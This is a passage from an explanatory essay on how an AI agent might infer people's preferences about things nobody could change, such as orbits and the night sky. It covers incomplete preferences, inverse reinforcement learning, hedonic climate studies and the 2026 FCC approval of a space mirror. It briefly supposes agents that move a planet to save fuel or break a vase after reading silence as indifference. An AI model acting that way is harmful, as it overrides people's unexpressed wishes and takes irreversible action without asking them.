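Dubra and colleagues proved that such a set exists whenever a person's preferences are transitive and meet two other standard conditions, independence and continuity. Independence means that if Nadia prefers p to q, she still prefers p when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead. Continuity roughly means that a preference can't suddenly reverse at the end of a series of ever smaller changes. The theorem also needs a technical condition on the range of outcomes, which any finite list satisfies. The set isn't quite unique, because adding the sum of Nadia's two scores as a third score would change nothing. An outcome that does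 at least as well on both scores also does at least as well on their sum.

Aumann had used a single function that gives one thing a higher score than another whenever the person prefers it. But such a function also ranks things that she doesn't rank herself. Adding Nadia's scores together gives 15 for the present sky and 13 for the brighter one, while counting the walking score twice gives 20 and 22. Both totals are consistent with every preference Nadia has, yet they put the skies in opposite orders. With $50 added to the brighter sky, the simple total is 15 for each, and an agent using it would wrongly conclude that Nadia was exactly indifferent, when the tie came from how the agent chose to weigh her scores.

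Economists who measure well-being face the same difficulty. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, argue that when people's preferences are incomplete, any method of producing a complete ranking for policy requires a normative choice about how to fill the gaps. An agent that wants to give each possible night sky a single score must also make such a choice, and it should admit that the choice is its own.

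The set of functions can also describe somebody who has no view at all. Suppose the postman accepts only that more money is better than less. His set must then include functions that put the two positions of Venus any distance apart, in either direction, so no sum of money would settle the question, and his gap has no limit, while Nadia's is $500 wide. The functions don't show why he has a gap, since they would be the same whether he had never thought about Venus or had thought about it for years and given up.

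### Choices from different menus

So far, people have reported their own lack of preference. Many economists would rather watch what people choose, but an unranked pair is easy to miss that way. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, a summary of a doctoral dissertation, explains that a person who can't decide between x and y but has to take one will take one, and somebody with complete preferences could have made the same choice.

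Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that choices from several menus can reveal more than a single choice does. Suppose Nadia may name every option she would be content with. Offered the present sky and a brighter sky, she names both, and so does an indifferent person. If the menu also includes the brighter sky with $50, the indifferent person names only that option, since it beats the plain brighter sky and therefore beats the present sky as well. Nadia drops the plain brighter sky, because the same sky with $50 is better, but she keeps the present one. She would not treat the two skies differently if she ranked them as equal. This is the small-improvement test again, but an observer can now run it without asking Nadia how she feels.

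In general, people who are indifferent between two options accept both or reject both whenever both are available. Indecisive people accept one and reject the other from some menu, but accept the rejected option from another menu that still includes the first. Nadia's choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard consistency condition in economics, so Eliaz and Ok had to replace it with a weaker one.

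Someone who always accepts or rejects two skies together might be indifferent between them, or might be unable to compare them. Eliaz and Ok rule out the second possibility by assuming that, for any two options a person can't compare, some third option compares differently with each. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that this assumption puts no further limit on which patterns of choice the theory can explain. Choices therefore can't confirm the assumption, so the test can't prove that someone is indifferent, although it can detect indecision.

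Letting people decline to choose avoids the problem if they choose only when some option is at least as good as every other, and otherwise put off the decision. An indifferent person would then accept either sky, while Nadia would pick neither, because to her neither is at least as good as the other. Refusal would therefore show that the pair is unranked, and acceptance of both would show indifference, without any further assumption. This would be awkward to arrange for the actual sky, though, because declining to choose leaves it as it is.

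### Gift cards in the laboratory

In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021, revised September 2025), the economist Georgios Gerasimou tested these ideas on 282 people. Half had to choose every time, and the other half were free not to. Gerasimou compared three explanations of each person's choices. The person might have complete preferences, or might have incomplete preferences and accept any option that no other option beats, or might have incomplete preferences and put off choosing when no option is best.

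The options were six pairs of £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants. Each subject saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs and could tick as many pairs as they liked. Subjects in the free group could also click "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer picked one of the 50 menus, and the subject received a pair of cards from it and some cash.

The payments gave people a reason to answer honestly. Those who had ticked some of the options chose again from the menu, and they lost some cash if they took something they hadn't ticked. Those who had ticked everything got a pair at random, which makes no difference to an indifferent person, but anyone with a favourite could get something worse. Putting off the choice cost a little money, so people had some reason not to do it out of laziness.

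Nearly 60 per cent of the subjects fitted one of the three explanations well, and incomplete preferences best described 22 per cent of all subjects, or about 60 people. In the summary published with the data, Gerasimou (2026) gives a slightly lower overall figure of about 55 per cent, made up of 33 per cent with complete preferences and the same 22 per cent with incomplete ones.

An earlier version, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), gives the results for each group. A person counted as well explained if changing at most 10 of their 50 decisions would make them fit perfectly. No simulated subject choosing at random came close to meeting this standard. Incomplete preferences best described 12 of the 76 people who met it in the forced group and 45 of the 78 who met it in the free group.

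An agent that made everyone pick a sky would find far fewer undecided people than one that let them decline, partly because people who must choose can't show that they would rather not. The first agent could easily conclude, wrongly, that the population had firm opinions.

In that version, 36 of the 57 people with incomplete preferences made choices that separated the options they were indifferent between from those they couldn't compare. So the same person can be indifferent about one pair of things and undecided about another. If an agent learned that Nadia didn't care about Jupiter, it couldn't infer her view of the Moon from that.

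Other experiments disagree about how common this is. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues also let some people pay a little to avoid choosing between real goods, and a model with incomplete preferences explained those people's behaviour better than the standard theory did. But Bouacida, whose subjects chose among paid tasks, found widespread indifference, and allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more of their choices. Gerasimou's 22 per cent is good evidence that some people haven't ranked every pair of options, even when the options are coffee-shop and supermarket vouchers. It isn't an estimate of how many people have yet to form any preferences about the sky, which could well be most people.

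Gerasimou points out that telling indifference from indecision is useful to governments. If a community is indifferent between planting trees and building a playground, its leaders can go ahead with either. But if people are undecided, it may be better to wait and give them information that would help them choose.

### Skies that were never on the menu

All these tests require people to choose between different versions of something, or at least to say which they would choose. Nobody offered the Athenians a choice of orbits, or money to accept a different one, so no archive contains the menus that Eliaz and Ok's method requires. Gerasimou's payments worked only because he could hand over the gift cards. An agent using the same method with planets would have to move one to learn whether people wanted that.

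One could reply that hypothetical choices are enough. Raz's clarinettist with an offer from a law firm was hypothetical. And if Strawson's Weather Watchers can want snow, it makes sense to ask the postman whether he would rather have Venus where it is, and to ask again with $50 added to one option and then to the other.

This reply is right about a good deal. Aumann's worry about hypothetical situations is a reason not to insist on an answer, but researchers can still ask. A careful survey could offer "they are exactly equal to me" and "I can't say" as separate answers, and use the bonus to check whether people had picked the right one. But it would lack the penalty in Gerasimou's laboratory experiment, where a person with a favourite who claimed not to mind could end up with the wrong gift cards. In a survey about Venus, "I don't mind" carries no such risk and is probably the quickest way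 to finish.

The hypothetical test also measures a person's attitude just after hearing the question. If the postman says that he can't choose and $50 doesn't help, the agent has good evidence that he isn't indifferent now. If he says firmly that Venus should stay, the bonus can't show whether his preference was latent or has only just formed, because a new preference can be worth as many dollars to him as an old one. Whether he would give the same answer next week is a separate question.

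## What does past behaviour reveal about things nobody could change?

An agent that can't offer people a choice of orbits might study the choices they have made about other things. Economists have long inferred preferences from what people buy and where they live. Computer scientists do something similar in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function (a score for every outcome) that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two approaches.

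Both often assume that people usually pick the option they value most but sometimes pick a worse one. If U(a) is the utility of action a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = exp(U(a)) / Σ exp(U(b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that this rule covers many kinds of behaviour, including demonstrating a task, correcting a robot's arm and switching the robot off. They also multiply the utilities by a number that measures how reliably the person picks the best option, which we can set to 1.

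### Why the orbit drops out

On a winter evening, Nadia can turn her heating on or leave it off. Warmth scores 1 if she turns it on and 0 if she doesn't. The Earth's orbit scores 1 in both cases, because the Earth stays at its present distance from the Sun whatever she does. Let w be the weight she gives to warmth, after allowing for the bill, and v the weight she gives to keeping the present orbit. Then U(on) = w + v and U(off) = v, so

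P(on) = exp(w + v) / [exp(w + v) + exp(v)] = exp(w) / [exp(w) + 1].

The factor exp(v) appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. If w is 2, Nadia turns the heating on 88 per cent of the time, whether v is 0, 50 or minus 50. She would heat her house the same way whether she longed for the orbit to change or would be heartbroken if it did.

Observing more actions wouldn't help, because the same factor would appear in all of them. Nor does it help that heating would be worth more on a wider, colder orbit, because Nadia has only ever made choices on this one, and they show only how much she values warmth here.

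Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general version for people who plan ahead. They considered exogenous variables, which depend only on their own past, not on anyone's actions, and gave the weather as one example. Although such a variable can affect everything else in a person's life, we cannot identify the reward function by observing people who share it and act optimally, no matter how many we observe.

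This need not matter for prediction. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents crossing a grid where the wind pushed them about but they could not affect it. A program that observed four agents, each used to different winds, still inferred the wrong reward function. But a new agent trained on that function behaved optimally under a wind pattern none of the four had faced. The error was harmless because the new agent could not control the wind either. If it had been able to steer the wind, it would have needed the missing part of the reward function to determine which way the wind should blow.

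*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern across the field. Many studies could ignore the ambiguity because every reward function that fitted the data gave the same answer to the question being studied. Problems appeared when researchers used a learned function in a new environment. Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve this because, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), several functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data.

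One way to get a definite answer is to assume more at the start. Rolland and colleagues also modelled a firm whose productivity rises and falls for reasons outside its control. They could recover its reward function exactly by assuming that the firm cared only about its output, capital and investment, so that productivity mattered only because it changed output. An agent could similarly assume that people care about the orbit only because of its effects on harvests and temperatures, which would leave no gap to fill. But the agent would then be assuming an answer to the hard question, which is whether people care about anything beyond those effects.

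### What an observer may conclude

Suppose the observer begins with a range of guesses about v and updates them by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of guesses that made the observed choice likely and lowers the others. Every value of v makes Nadia's evenings equally likely. So if the observer's starting beliefs about w and v are independent, meaning that learning one weight would say nothing about the other, then

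p(v | choices) = p(v).

Ten thousand evenings leave the belief about the orbit where it started.

Nadia's behaviour gives some evidence about her preference over orbits if the observer thinks that the two weights are correlated. Her heating choices are probably weak evidence, but she also owns a meadow, which she can mow or leave wild. Suppose the observer gives even odds that she cares about keeping the present orbit, and thinks that 80 per cent of people who care about the orbit also care about wild land, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Someone who cares about wild land leaves the meadow wild 88 per cent of the time, and someone who doesn't is equally likely to mow it or leave it wild.

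If Nadia leaves the meadow wild once, the probability that she cares about the orbit rises from 50 to 58 per cent. If she leaves it wild ten years running, the probability rises to about 80 per cent. It can never go higher, because by then the observer is nearly certain that she cares about wild land, and the observer assumes that only 80 per cent of such people care about the orbit. Nadia's mowing cannot show whether that assumption is right, and anyone who doubts it will learn much less from her meadow.

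Past behaviour is respectable evidence here, since a wish to leave wild things alone can extend to Jupiter. What someone did with her meadow may be the closest available evidence of her views on the planet.

### A weight of zero

Estimation programs usually report a number for every weight. They often start from a prior centred on zero, and an estimate stays there if the data contain no information about that weight. After 10,000 evenings, a program might put Nadia's weight on warmth at 2, give or take 0.03. If its estimate for her weight on the orbit started at 0, give or take 10, it will still be 0, give or take 10. Somebody who reads the estimates and skips the margins of error will conclude that Nadia is indifferent to the orbit, even though the data provide no evidence against a passionate attachment.

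Keeping the margins of error only partly solves the problem. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies each possible change by the average weight, which is zero. It therefore expects that moving the planet would leave Nadia no worse off, and would move it to save a little fuel. The uncertainty affects the decision only if the agent can wait or ask her first, because then it can consider how much her answer might matter.

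The formula also assumes that Nadia's preferences are complete, since it gives every outcome a single utility. If she hasn't formed a preference about the orbit, there is no true v to estimate, but the program will still print a number.

### Alice, the robot and the vases

People arrange the places where they live, so the state of a room is already evidence of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning method based on this observation. In its example, Alice tells her household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she had walked carelessly, she would most likely have broken it, so she probably wanted it whole.

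The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, tries different weights for Alice's reward function. For each set of weights, it simulates what she would have done up to now, using the exponential rule above, and calculates how likely she was to leave the room as the robot found it. It then adjusts the weights to make that state more likely, and repeats. Finally, the robot adds the inferred rewards to its instructions and plans its route.

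Shah and colleagues tested this in five small simulated worlds. They chose the features by hand and gave the program an exact description of how each world worked, so the tests were a proof of concept.

In the first world, a robot that followed only its instructions walked straight through a vase in the middle of the room. The new method gave broken vases a negative weight, so the robot walked around the vase.

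The second world added a toy train running along a track, which would break if the robot stepped on it. The robot learned to avoid that too. It gave no weight to where the train was at any given moment, because the train's position did nothing to explain what Alice had done. (A rival robot, which paid a penalty for any departure from the state it found, broke the train immediately to stop it moving.)

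In the third, the robot had no instructions. It found three apple trees and a basket containing two apples, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and carried on picking them.

In the fourth, the train needed batteries. Alice had started with two, and the robot found one left and the train running. It inferred that she wanted the train to run, and delivered the remaining battery even when its instructions mentioned only the door. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, since an observer can barely distinguish using up a battery from wanting to be rid of it.

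The fifth world is the most relevant to preferences about planets. The vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but directly on the robot's route. Alice would have left it intact whether she loved or hated it, so the method gave broken vases a weight close to zero. The robot then walked over the vase and broke it.

The living-room example shows the cancellation. The program gave the far-away vase a weight near zero for much the same reason that it gave the train's position none. Neither helped to explain Alice's behaviour. Zero happened to be correct for the train, because the researchers had designed an Alice who didn't mind where it was, but it was badly wrong for the vase. The program could not have worked out from the observed rooms which of the two weights was right.

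Shah and colleagues found that when the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it left the far-away vase intact. Some of her possible starting points would have put the vase in her way, so the unbroken vase was again evidence of her preferences. This reasoning doesn't extend to the orbit, because no one in history could have disturbed it from any starting point.

A longer record of behaviour doesn't help either. In the tests, the longer the robot assumed that Alice had been in the room, the more confident it became that she cared about keeping the vase unbroken. People have lived on Earth for some 300,000 years without disturbing its orbit, but that doesn't show that they care about it, because they never had the chance to change it.

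Shah and colleagues noted that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but that their method would not infer this preference because the oxygen is there in spite of human action. They thought this limitation mattered little for household robots but might matter for more capable AI systems. Nobody doubts that people want oxygen, so if a method misses that preference, its failure to find one about orbits shouldn't convince anyone that people are indifferent to them.

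In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues extended the idea to simulated robots with continuous movement. Their program sometimes learned a skill, such as balancing on one leg, from a single snapshot. They stressed that the program must separate what the user "couldn't control" from what the user deliberately designed. Even things within someone's control may not reflect their preferences. A person's room may be messy because they are too busy to clean it, so the mess is weak evidence of how clean they would like it to be.

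Later work on household robots has partly moved towards using people's stated reasons. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe tidying preferences using four explicit considerations, such as whether an item is easy to reach and whether people would expect to find it there. Their planner, guided by participants' preferences, produced arrangements close to the participants' own. This is a good way to learn where someone keeps household items, but it still concerns objects that people can move.

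The 2026 work on discrete choice reports a proof that a learned reward function will transfer to new settings, even if the program hasn't fully identified it, provided that the observed environments differ in the right way. Human history doesn't offer that variation for planetary orbits, which have stayed the same apart from slow natural drift and which nobody has been able to change.

### Moving to better weather

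The cancellation requires that a feature be the same whichever action a person takes. Being unable to change the feature doesn't guarantee this. Nobody in Minnesota can make January warmer, but people who can afford it can move to San Diego. Temperature then differs between the options, so its weight stays in the formula.

Albouy, Graf and colleagues (2016), in *Climate Amenities, Climate Change, and American Quality of Life*, used this to estimate what Americans would pay for different climates. If people like a place, they will accept higher housing costs and lower wages to live there. Albouy and colleagues compared 2,057 areas of the mainland United States, using the 2000 census and daily temperatures from 1970 to 1999. They adjusted wages for workers' skills and housing costs for the type of home, then combined them into an index of what people give up to live in each area:

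quality of life = 0.33 × difference in housing costs − 0.50 × difference in wages.

If housing in a town costs about 10 per cent more than average and comparable workers earn about 4 per cent less, its residents are giving up roughly 5 per cent of their income to live there. Some of that pays for the climate and the rest for hills, coastline and other attractions, which the researchers tried to separate from climate.

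They found people like days averaging about 65°F (18°C) best. Compared with a year of such days, a year at 40°F (4°C) would be as bad as losing 21.5 per cent of income, and a year at 80°F (27°C) as bad as losing 25.4 per cent. For someone earning $50,000, that is about $29 for each cold day and $35 for each hot one. Because the hot day is 15°F from the ideal and the cold one is 25°F from it, people pay about twice as much per degree to avoid heat as to avoid cold. These figures leave out the cost of heating and cooling the home.

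The estimates assume that the attractions the researchers failed to measure don't vary with the climate, which nobody can test. The results held up fairly well when the researchers compared only places within the same state. The two losses became 22.3 and 22.0 per cent, though the gap between heat and cold was less certain. The method also identifies only what people would pay for a small change from their current climate. To estimate the effect of a large change, Albouy and colleagues had to assume the shape of people's preferences. On that basis, they calculated that warming of 7.3°F by 2100 would be equivalent to losing between 1 and 4 per cent of income a year.

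Where people choose to live can provide a little evidence about how they value the Earth's tilt, which causes the seasons. A family that moves from Minnesota to the Californian coast trades strong seasons for mild ones. Albouy and colleagues found no consistent sign that people pay for seasons as such. This finding would be relevant to an agent considering straightening the Earth's axis.

### Travelling to a darker sky

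People can also travel to see a different sky. In *Artificial Light at Night Erodes Cultural Ecosystem Services at Scale*, Smith, Beeco and colleagues studied visitors to nine parks on the Colorado Plateau, in the American Southwest, that are officially recognised for their dark skies. Interviewers approached visitors around nightfall on 82 occasions in 2021 and 2022, and 634 people completed the survey. The main analysis used 333 who had come to watch or photograph the night sky or to look for nocturnal animals.

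For each of them, the model compared the chosen park with the 35 others in the region by journey cost, that night's weather and the state of the sky. It used the same exponential formula as the example of Nadia's heating. Visitors sometimes accepted a longer and more expensive journey to reach a darker park, so the researchers could express the value of darkness in dollars.

They measured the sky in two ways. One was the ratio of artificial to natural light, and visitors would pay about $18 per trip to reduce it by 0.1. The other was a version of the Bortle scale, which runs from 1 for the best skies to 9 for the worst and here also took account of moonlight, haze and cloud. Visitors would pay about $45 per trip for an improvement of one step. In the model using the light ratio, they would also pay $97 for wind that was 5 kilometres an hour weaker and $35 for a night one degree Celsius warmer.

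Smith and colleagues then simulated the sky at each park worsening by a tenth of its normal variation. In the simulation, visitors lost between $23 million and $65.5 million in value over four months, depending on the measure and on how many people the visitor counts represented. *Light pollution may be erasing millions of dollars in value*, a news report on the research, presented such simulated losses as losses that light pollution had already caused.

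This is good evidence that some people want dark skies enough to pay for them. It doesn't show how many do, because the interviewers met only people who had already gone to a dark-sky park. About half of those who came for the night had household incomes of at least $100,000. The model also treats all visitors as having the same tastes. If Nadia drove to Utah to look at the stars, the model would include her love of darkness but not her wish for a well-lit walk home.

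Anything the parks have in common also cancels out of the comparison. All 36 lie under practically the same stars and Moon. A visitor's choice of park can show how much she values a clear view of the Moon, but not whether she would mind if somebody removed it.

### From the weather to the planets

An agent can learn a lot from past behaviour about people's preferences for weather, something about their preferences for the night sky, and almost nothing about their preferences for planetary orbits. Weather varies greatly from place to place, so where people live is some evidence of the weather they prefer, as is their spending on roofs, coats and heating. The darkness of the sky varies too, but few people choose a home or a holiday because of it, and the stars differ only with latitude. Everywhere on Earth has the same orbit, so choosing where to live on Earth reveals no preference about it.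 Even a decision about moving to Mars, where a year lasts 687 days, would reveal little, because people would probably have other reasons for going or staying.

Where people choose to live is much better evidence about how nature affects their daily lives than about whether they care what nature is like apart from those effects. A woman who moves to San Diego to escape the snow may be glad that it still snows in Minnesota, and might be sorry if an agent stopped it everywhere. Her move shows only that she didn't want to live with snow herself.

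### Wanting less

All these methods treat preferences as fixed before the choice, but people may stop wanting what they can't have. In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences that adjust to what is available adaptive preferences. His model was the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and declares them sour.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people unconsciously adjust their preferences to relieve the pain of wanting something out of reach. A farmer who once hated losing his crops to late frosts might come to feel, sincerely, that a hard spring is good for the soil and for the character. He would not complain about frost or pay to avoid it. An agent that studied him would find him content, though a few decades earlier it would have found that he strongly wished for milder springs.

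A man who says nothing about the frosts may still have a latent wish for them to stop, which would return if someone offered to end them. Or he may have lost that wish completely and now prefer the frosts. Elster thought that satisfying such an adapted preference wasn't good enough, since the fox who called the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them would have done better with the grapes. Elster also saw that if preferences adapted without limit, they would be useless as a guide, because people would end up satisfied whatever anyone did.

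Albouy and colleagues found that southern households pay more than northern ones to avoid cold. People who hate cold may have moved south, or each group may have adapted to its own climate. House prices would look the same whether northerners had adapted by buying better coats and taking up skiing or by talking themselves out of minding the cold. In the first case, cold really does them less harm, and an agent can take the lower amount they pay at face value. In the second, that amount understates what they would gain from milder winters.

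Elster's mechanism requires a frustrated wish, so it is far more plausible for weather than for orbits. Frost, drought and long winters have hurt people for as long as there have been farms, which gave people good reason to learn to accept them. Hardly anyone can have badly wanted a longer year or a more distant Jupiter, so people who say nothing about the planets are unlikely to have given up a wish to change them. People who seem content with the weather may well have given up such a wish, even though weather is where the agent has the most past behaviour to learn from.

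## What happened when such things did become changeable?

People can now change some things they once couldn't. Each case is a rough natural experiment in which we can compare what people said when nobody could change the thing with what they did once somebody could.

If people had a latent preference, they should object or approve soon after hearing the news, for reasons they already held. If they had no preference yet, many should be unsure, and their answers should depend a good deal on who explains the matter. If they were indifferent, they should not bother to object, even when they have heard about the change and could easily do so. These signs overlap, since someone can object quickly because of a view formed that morning. But they are more informative than an old archive, because people now have a reason to speak.

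### The night sky since 2019

About 2,000 active satellites orbited the Earth at the start of 2019. That May, SpaceX launched the first batch for Starlink, its internet service, and people saw a line of bright dots crossing the sky. By July 2026 there were more than 14,500 active satellites, over 10,000 of them Starlink's (Randolph, 2026, *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers*). Companies have proposed another 1.7 million, including a million that SpaceX wants to launch to carry data centres.

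In July 2026 the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs large telescopes in Chile, announced a study of how these plans would affect the night sky. The astronomer Olivier Hainaut simulated the position, motion and brightness of every present and planned satellite constellation. ESO's *Beyond the limit* (2026) reports that SpaceX's million satellites would put hundreds of moving lights in view for much of each night, and at times several thousand, about as many as the stars a person can see in good conditions. Even if SpaceX made the satellites too faint for the naked eye, a typical camera on ESO's Very Large Telescope would lose up to 28 per cent of its field of view.

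Hainaut proposed a limit of 100,000 satellites, including those already in orbit, all fainter than magnitude 7 (higher magnitudes are fainter). At that level, astronomers would lose about as much observing as they already lose to equipment failure and similar problems. He added that the limit isn't sharp and that he would prefer 50,000.

The limit makes sense for telescopes, because magnitude 7 is roughly where a satellite becomes too faint to saturate the detectors of a camera like the one at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. ESO notes that satellites this faint are also invisible to the naked eye, but calls this a coincidence. So a government that adopted the limit would keep the new satellites out of Nadia's view when she goes stargazing, without anyone having considered what she wanted. If the detectors could handle brighter satellites, the same reasoning could have led to a limit that let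 visible satellites fill her sky.

### Sunlight for sale

Starlink satellites reflect sunlight as a side effect. Reflect Orbital, a Californian start-up founded in 2021, wants to reflect it on purpose and sell the light after dark to solar farms, building sites and search-and-rescue teams. It hopes to have 50,000 mirrors in orbit by 2035. Its first satellite, Eärendil-1, would unfold a reflector 18 metres on a side and light a patch of ground about five kilometres wide.

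Reports of how bright this would be differ, partly because two of ESO's figures are similar. Someone standing in a beam would see a single satellite four times brighter than the full Moon. Someone outside every beam would see hundreds of satellites, each about as bright as Venus. With all 50,000 in orbit, scattered light would also make the whole night sky "up to three to four times brighter overall". A reader who confused the single-beam and whole-sky figures might think that one mirror could quadruple the brightness of the sky everywhere. Randolph gives the whole-sky figure without the "up to". HeadTopics' *Space mirror satellite Eärendil-1 faces growing backlash over safety and environmental concerns*, which reposts a CNN report, gives only the single-beam figure.

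In a city like Munich, where street lighting already hides the stars, the mirrors would be the only "stars" visible. The postman who never thought about Venus would see hundreds of lights resembling it.

An American company needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to operate a satellite's radio. The FCC opened Reflect Orbital's application to public comment in February 2026. By the time of its decision, it had received nearly 1,900 comments, most of them against the mission, according to The Space Review's *Getting to yes—or no*.

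The FCC approved the satellite on 9 July. Its Space Bureau's *Order and Authorization* (2026) found that the company had met the rules on radio interference and orbital debris, and held that effects on optical astronomy "fall outside our review and authorization of the space station". The National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major actions, didn't help the objectors either, because the Bureau was approving the use of radio frequencies and considered the satellite's mirror too remote from that.

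The Bureau also answered the objections in case it was wrong about its authority. It thought that one short-lived test satellite was unlikely to do the harm people feared, and that the benefits of testing new technology outweighed the small risk. It noted that the law requires opponents to show that a new technology is against the public interest.

The Bureau read their letters and concluded that most of their concerns were outside its remit. Nobody else in the American government was in a position to ask the wider question of whether people want a brighter sky. Launches, remote sensing and communications each have a licensing agency, but The Space Review points out that responsibility for other activities in orbit remains unclear. The approval therefore tells us very little about what people want.

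DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, asked the full FCC to overturn the decision, SatNews reported in August (*DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval of Reflect Orbital's Space-Mirror*, 2026). Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, the American Bird Conservancy and Environment America joined the petition.

The mirror is late. Reflect Orbital's *Application* (2025) gave a launch date of no earlier than 24 April 2026, and in July the launch was still due before the end of the year. David (2026), in *Reflect Orbital wants to launch thousands of sunlight-beaming mirrors to space*, now puts the first launch in 2027. That satellite, Eärendil-0, will not carry a mirror. It will test the controls and communications from April 2027 at the earliest, according to BGR's *Astronomers Object To This New Sunlight-As-A-Service Program*. Eärendil-1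 will follow, and HeadTopics also expects it in 2027. The FCC's licence allows the company until July 2032.

People have been objecting to a change to the sky that they haven't seen. An agent can treat this as good news, because people can express a preference before anyone makes such a change, as long as somebody tells them about it first.

### What the letters asked for

People who write to the FCC about a satellite are not a random sample, and about two-thirds of the individual letters seem to follow one of two templates. Reflect Orbital (2026) attached both templates to its reply to the comments, evidently to suggest that the opposition was less impressive than its size implied.

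DarkSky's template lists four concerns: wildlife, human sleep and safety, astronomy, and debris in orbit. It also includes an optional sentence for the writer to explain why the night sky matters to them. The other template, from the anonymous website starryprinceton.org, lists six concerns, including glare that could endanger pilots, the loss of stars from view and the effect on tourism. People who use it ask the FCC to refuse permission outright, while those who use DarkSky's ask it to wait until an environmental review is complete.

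Nearly all of these concerns are about things that people valued long before 2026. They wanted to sleep, and some wanted migrating birds to find their way. An astronomer who had spent a career looking at faint galaxies didn't need a new preference to dislike a mirror that would hide them. This looks much more like discovering a preference than forming one, because once someone explained what the mirrors would do, people quickly objected based on what they already cared about.

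It is less clear that the letters show a preference about the sky apart from its effects, which was the hard question about Jupiter. On the face of it they don't, since someone who objects to the mirrors because of their effects on sleep or birds could accept a brighter sky that disturbed neither.

But people choose reasons that suit their reader. Anyone who wants the FCC to order an environmental review must explain in detail why the project may have a significant environmental effect. Research on birds and sleep might persuade it where a declaration of love for the Milky Way would not, so more of the letter writers probably just want to see the stars than say so. Bear and Fitzgerald (2026), replying to the company jointly with DarkSky and PEER, listed "our experience of the night sky" alongside the human environment as something the mirrors could permanently alter. Even Reflect Orbital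 described the main concerns as astronomy and the enjoyment of dark skies, and called wildlife, sleep and tourism secondary. Visitors also paid more to reach a darker park, which is evidence that some people want the view itself.

A signature on a template letter, like one on the petition about Venus, can't show whether the signer already held the view. The 1,200 letters show that many people were willing to object, but they all repeat reasons someone else wrote, so together they are little better evidence of what people think than one letter would be.

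### Everyone who didn't write

Eighteen hundred letters is about one for every 190,000 people in the United States, and some came from abroad. What should an agent conclude about the people who didn't write?

People who filed no comment on application SAT-LOA-20250701-00129, a company's plan to brighten the night sky, were not necessarily indifferent to it. They had a chance to object, but they may not have known about the plan. The headline quotation in BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *'People have no idea this is happening.'* (2026) is surely right about most people, and the procedure for filing a comment is not widely known either.

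People may not know when something becomes changeable. Somebody can now change the sky, but most people haven't heard about it, so their silence is only slightly more informative than the Athenians' was. A rule that puts the burden on objectors still treats that silence as consent, which is the same mistake as letting Abian dispose of the Moon because nobody else had voted.

A poll reaches people who would never write to the FCC. The Outer Space Institute's *OSI Outer Space Survey* (2022) questioned a representative sample of 1,520 American adults online in January 2022. When it asked whether there should be limits on the number of satellites that companies can launch, 69 per cent answered yes, 13 per cent no, and 19 per cent "not sure/can't say". (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

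This is better evidence than the letters that opposition to unlimited launches extends beyond astronomers, but it is weaker evidence of how people feel about the night sky. The question didn't mention the stars, and a person might want limits because of collisions, distrust of large companies, or a general feeling that most things should have limits. The question also came without warning, in a survey that went on to cover space tourism, weapons and alien life, so some of the 69 per cent may have formed their view only when asked.

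The unsure group, at 19 per cent or nearly 290 people, was larger than the group that opposed limits. Some of them may have had no preference yet. Others may have been torn, like Nadia, since satellites also bring the internet to remote farms. The poll had no separate answer for people who didn't mind, so they may be in this group too, or among those who said no. The poll doesn't distinguish between these groups, but an agent that left the unsure responses out of its report, as people often do with "don't knows", would omit the best sign in the data that some preferences were still unformed.

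### One mirror at a time

The FCC considered only one Reflect Orbital satellite and dismissed objections to the other 49,999 as speculation about the company's plans. It said it would review any later application on its merits. Reflect Orbital had asked for this approach, and argued that data from one mirror would help to decide how many there should be and where they should not shine.

That argument has some merit. One mirror is easy to undo. The FCC accepted the company's calculation that Eärendil-1 would fall out of orbit within a year of finishing its mission, even if nobody steered it down. A test might also reveal problems that simulations had missed.

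But the sky could change greatly without any single satellite making much difference. At the upper end of ESO's estimate, the full fleet of 50,000 mirror satellites would make the night sky four times as bright as it is now. That would add 300 per cent to the present brightness, or an average of 0.006 per cent per satellite, which is too little for anyone to see.

Suppose Nadia notices a change only when the background of the sky gets 5 per cent brighter. If the company launches its 50,000 mirrors one by one and asks her each time whether tonight's sky looks different from last night's, she will always say no. If it instead asks her to compare each sky with the one she knew in 2019, she will notice a difference after about 830 mirrors, and by the end she will no longer be able to see most of the stars. The same thing happens with the row of coffee cups, where each added grain of sugar is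 too little to taste but the total is not.

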